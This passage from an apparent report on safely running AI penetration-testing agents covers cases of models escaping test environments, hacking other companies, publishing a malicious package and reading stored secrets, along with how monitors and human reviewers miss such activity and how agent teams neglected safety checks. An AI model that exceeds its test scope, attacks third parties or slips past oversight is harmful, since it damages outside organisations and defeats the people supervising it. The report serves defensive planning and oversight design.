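The last case is the easiest to get wrong, since the researcher may be happy for the agent to use the key. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a US appeals court held in 2016 that a platform could bar an outside company even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company, according to Mondaq. But Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that on 5 August 2026 an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed with a claim that Perplexity's AI agents, which were acting for customers, broke the CFAA by covertly entering those customers' accounts. Neither case involved a security test, so a facility would be unwise to treat a researcher's consent as enough.

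An agent that finds such a key should therefore report it without trying it. The test then leaves out a route that the intruders of 2020 used to move between institutions. Centres that share many users could cover this route by agreeing in advance to a joint test, with each centre authorising the part on its own machines.

### Anthropic and Irregular

Two organisations that agree to a test may understand the agreement differently. Anthropic blames the open internet connection in its hacking exercises on a misunderstanding with its outside tester, Irregular, but also calls it a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. These explanations differ slightly, since a misconfiguration could be a technical error even if both companies had the same expectations.

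The public account comes almost entirely from Irregular's customers. Meta also blamed an Irregular misconfiguration after one of Meta's models hacked another company during a test. Irregular did not immediately respond to Independent Tribune's request for comment. Anthropic says both it and Irregular could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs, but it decided to make repairs as if it alone were responsible.

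Anthropic has since asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow the same practices. Before each evaluation, the tester should verify that the environment is sealed and have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. During the evaluation, a monitor that has been given the test's scope should end any run that violates it and alert a person. A facility that hires a testing company could require the same checks in its contract and name the person on each side who must see the results.

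### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, Anthropic was the target of a disputed test. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents got in through third-party software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

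Cathedral had some permission for the test, which Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026) says took place under Anthropic's vulnerability-disclosure programme. But Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays reporting by *The Washington Post*. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

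The two sides also describe the attack differently. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the third-party tools. Both claims could be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful route. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

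Outsiders can't judge the accusation without knowing which rule Anthropic means. Either way, Cathedral found a real weakness. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Post* and said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it had a commercial reason to make the finding sound serious.

Anthropic can authorise attacks on its own systems, but testing software that a supplier runs on its own servers may need the supplier's consent too. A supercomputing centre could face the same question. It can avoid the argument over disclosure by making outside testers work from a machine that the centre controls and records, as Stanford did for both its human testers and its agents.

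### How long can someone watch?

At Stanford, a researcher watched the agents at all times while someone from the IT department watched the network. Each could notice problems the other might miss, such as an agent choosing the wrong target or a server beginning to fail.

This arrangement would be hard to sustain if testing ran continuously. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one observer on duty takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Two observers take 8.4 people, before allowing for holidays and illness, and NCSA's whole security team had nine.

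One 16-hour test a week is more realistic. It needs 32 hours of watching, which is most of a full-time job. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional tester, the watching would cost about $100,000 a year, more than six times the $15,000 in model fees for the cheaper version of ARTEMIS.

Having an observer present doesn't mean that the observer can assess every action. If agents take N actions an hour and a person needs s seconds to judge each one, the number of reviewers required is:

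R = N × s / 3,600

The table assumes 30 seconds per action, which is enough to read a short command and its target but not a long script.

| Activity | Actions an hour | Time one reviewer has for each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent taking one action a minute | 60 | 60 seconds | 0.5 |
| Hugging Face intrusion, average | 163 | 22 seconds | 1.4 |
| Hugging Face intrusion, busiest day | 320 | 11 seconds | 2.7 |
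| Eight sub-agents, each taking one action a minute | 480 | 7.5 seconds | 4.0 |

The average rate of actions during the intrusion is based on the four and a half days in Hugging Face's record. Cohen and colleagues say the agents took roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, which would more than double that rate.

### Approving, sampling or stopping

A facility can require a person to approve every action before it happens, ask for approval only of selected actions, or let the agent work while someone watches with the power to stop it. At 320 actions an hour, the demands on staff differ greatly:

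| Arrangement | Staff time per hour of agent activity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 2 hours 40 minutes | The agent keeps waiting, and reviewers may approve out of habit |
| Approve a selected 5 per cent | 8 minutes | Harmful actions outside the selection go ahead |
| Watch and stop | 1 hour | Harm can occur before the observer notices |

Having a person approve every action makes sense for short tests of fragile equipment, but in a long test it removes most of the benefit of using an agent. At about 30 seconds per approval, a run of 1,900 actions would need almost 16 hours of approvals. The run in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package was about that long.

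The value of selective approval depends on which actions are sent for review. In a random 5 per cent sample, any given harmful action has a 5 per cent chance of being included. If there are 20 harmful actions, the chance of including at least one is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰), but most of the others will go ahead without review. It is better to select actions by their possible consequences, for example those that connect to a new machine, use a credential the agent has found or change data. If the selection includes 90 per cent of harmful actions and the reviewer rejects 80 per cent of those, review stops 72 per cent of all harmful actions.

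OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes agents that find and repair flaws, while people review only the consequential changes and independently check that the repairs work. A supercomputing centre could also assign an observer with the power to stop the agent, at least until the centre has some experience with the product.

### When reviewers dismiss real warnings

Human review is useful only if people take warnings seriously, and repeated false alarms make this harder. Anthropic saw a version of this problem in the exercises it uses to train models. By spring 2026, automated monitors were flagging flawed exercises faster than staff could repair or remove them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the flawed exercises stayed in use.

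Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened or why. Fatigue is one possible cause, and poorly explained warnings from the monitors are another. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning and trying to make the monitors more precise.

People can also trust automation too much. Anthropic says it relied largely on the configuration of the test environment to contain its models, and neither company noticed for months that the configuration was wrong. Staff could similarly stop checking the alerts a triage agent closes after it has made a long run of correct decisions.

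A reviewer's overall accuracy may not reveal either problem. In the earlier network example, 8.6 per cent of alerts were real after triage, so someone who dismissed them all unread would be right 91 per cent of the time. A facility can measure attention more directly by adding known attacks to the queue and counting how many the reviewer recognises.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

Some designs use agents to supervise other agents, which saves staff time but can leave nobody responsible for the whole system. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents ran on Anthropic models.

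One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis in the 100-patient test would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, even if the software correctly sent home everyone without sepsis. The researchers wanted to see whether teams of agents gave up more safety than a single agent.

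Teams running on Mythos Preview caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent did, by an average of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about one point for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest of the five on another task.

Records of the agents' work suggest that much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software for harmful results. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as someone else's job.

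Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions emphasised safety. The best results came when the manager wrote a document setting out safety requirements for the whole system and one agent also became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system.

These were software and consulting tasks, not penetration tests, but the structure resembles that of ARTEMIS, which has a supervisor and sub-agents. A sub-agent that scans one group of machines may not detect that the team is overloading a server. The experiment suggests that one agent should be responsible for the whole test and able to halt the others. A person should still have final authority, because the safety lead runs on the same kind of model as the other agents.

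People can also leave a problem to someone else, as may have happened with the agents' message board at OpenAI.

### Who may stop the agent, and how soon?

OpenAI's new rules address part of this problem. Its monitoring system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Whoever is paged must pause the activity unless they can clear the alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

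Under the rule, staff could have paused the test much earlier on 19 July. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03. If notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes, staff would have paused the test at 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read 956 stored secrets and more than four and a half hours before staff began stopping the runs.

An agent can still do a lot in sixty minutes, about 320 actions at the rate of the busiest day at Hugging Face. A testing agent can reasonably have a shorter deadline because a false alarm costs little. Pausing ARTEMIS for an hour wastes at most $59 of model time, whereas stopping a whole cluster could waste thousands of dollars of research computing. The 30-minute rule therefore suits tests better than the computing jobs that a monitoring agent protects.

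OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, contact affected organisations and approve a restart. On a team of three or four, the same person may do several of these jobs. Anyone on duty should be able to stop a test without asking permission, but a second person should approve the restart. The team also needs a named substitute for nights and holidays; Bath's supercomputer manager was on leave when the 2020 attack began.

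### Who is liable when an agent harms someone else?

Cohen and colleagues say that no court has decided how to judge intent when an autonomous agent breaks into a system. They argue that a company could face a case under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it turned off a capable model's safeguards and left it with a route to outside networks. They rely partly on a provision against recklessly causing damage, but that provision applies only if someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, so a prosecutor would have to connect the agent's access to a person's intent.

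The 1991 appeal *United States v. Morris* may help prosecutors. The court upheld the conviction of a man who had released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. But he had deliberately released it onto the network, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic intended to keep their agents contained.

An executive order of June 2026 directs the US attorney general to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to access or damage computers illegally, which gives prosecutors more reason to test the law. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, because it is unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful agent would be an offence.

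Civil claims are easier to imagine because they need not depend on criminal intent. Independent Tribune's legal experts expect most claims to allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee. The victim could sue the agent's developer, the organisation that used it or both, and those two could then sue each other. People whose data leaked might also sue the organisation that the agent broke into.

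A facility can't assume that the vendor of its testing agent will pay for any harm the agent causes. Their contract may settle how they divide a loss, but it doesn't limit the rights of an outside victim. A new California law prevents defendants who developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology. Defendants may still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm or that others share the responsibility. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI.

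### Reporting an incident

Reporting duties depend on the country, the organisation and the data. A research body that NIS2 covers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that. An incident can count as significant if it seriously harms other organisations. Under EU data-protection law, organisations also have 72 hours to report a breach of personal data they are responsible for, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In the United States, the rules vary by state and type of data, and a research grant or contract may add others.

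These deadlines generally start when an organisation learns of the breach, so a victim that hasn't noticed an agent's intrusion may have nothing to report until the agent's operator contacts it. Anthropic began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after it identified its first three incidents.

Finding everyone who needs to be told can also be difficult. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* points out that Mythos 5 never connected to the 15 machines that installed its malicious package. The machines downloaded it from a public library, so a facility's own firewall records would not have listed them, and its staff would have needed the library's help to identify the victims.
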